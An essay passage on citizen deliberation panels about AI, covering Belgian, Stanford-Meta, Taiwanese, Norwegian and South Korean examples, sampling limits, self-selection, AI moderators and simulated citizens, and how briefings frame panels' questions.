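The recommendations of the 1976 Cambridge review board became law. Few panels on AI have had comparable influence. In early 2024, while Belgium chaired the meetings of EU ministers, its government brought together 60 residents, selected by lot, to discuss AI in Europe over three weekends. They questioned experts and wrote recommendations. But negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel's advice could affect only what came later. The panel's purpose was to collect advice, and it provides little evidence of how much members learned.

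Companies have made even vaguer commitments. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a separate forum sponsored by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters, unless the user had to approve each final step. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, a Cohere executive says the results show the importance of work the company was already doing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product that Meta changed as a result. The organisers planned a larger forum for 2026.

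Other exercises were intended for governments. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) drew on 26 citizens' views of AI in public services. According to Participedia, Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned "alignment assemblies" on generative AI to help it write policy.

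A Taiwanese workshop on AI regulation in December 2024 also measured how opinions moved. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) divides the spread of answers after the discussion by the spread before, so a figure below 1 means people moved closer together. Only 30% of participants changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. The ratio measures agreement rather than understanding, since a group can agree on a mistake.

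Governments can give a panel real power. In 2017 South Korea suspended work on two nuclear reactors and asked 471 citizens whether to finish them. About 60% said yes after a three-day session, and the government resumed construction, although the president had campaigned against nuclear power. The participants could see that their answer mattered, whereas many people at GM Nation? doubted that theirs would.

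### Cost, numbers and the briefing

Panels are expensive because organisers must find people, pay for their time and supply experts. They are also small. Even a perfectly random sample of 319 people has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and for the 52 people from Colorado it is almost 14 points. Defenders reply that ordinary polls are more precise but may measure opinions people formed on the spot. That is fair, but it also makes a panel a poor guide to what the public thinks now.

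Inviting people at random doesn't ensure that those who accept are representative. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the Norwegians on the original list took part. Of the participants, 61% had a degree and 81% had voted at the last election, compared with 36% and 69% of those who didn't take part. Weighting the results for age, sex and region left them almost unchanged, but weighting can't add the views of people who stay away because they dislike discussing politics with strangers.

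AI offers two ways to save money on citizen panels, and neither looks promising so far. One is to replace the citizens with AI agents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the survey records of the South Korean panel's members and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

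The other is to replace the moderator, as Stanford's online platform does by managing the speaking queue and prompting quiet people to talk. More than 90% of the Americans in the 2025 forum agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part. But *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment in Germany, found that people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI than one run by humans, and expected the discussion to be worse. These effects were weaker among people who saw more benefit in AI. A panel about AI that uses an AI moderator could therefore discourage the sceptics it most needs to hear from.

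Whoever writes the briefing has more influence than any moderator. At the forum on AI glasses, which Meta organised with Stanford, participants had to imagine a future in which such glasses were common for one set of questions, which presupposed the product's success. They could say who should make the rules, but the published proposals did not include keeping the glasses off the market. As at Asilomar, the organisers had chosen the question in advance. One in five participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

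Stanford replies that outsiders check the material. An advisory committee vetted the briefing on glasses, and reviewers including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group, vetted the one on agents. Participants also chose the questions for the experts. These safeguards help prevent slanted answers, but they do less to prevent the panel from being asked a narrow question. A panel that could add its own proposals, as the Cambridge board did, would be harder to steer.

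Panels teach only the people in the room, which is their hardest limit to overcome. At 319 people per forum, reaching 1% of American adults would take more than 8,000 forums. Supporters hope that other people will trust the conclusions of citizens like themselves, and some evidence from outside AI supports this. Beginning in 2010, Oregon convened panels of about two dozen voters to question both sides of a ballot measure for several days, then printed each panel's one-page findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In a survey experiment, the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read such a page knew more about the measure than people who did not. However, those readers were due to vote within weeks, which gave them a reason to study the page that most people reading about AI don't have.
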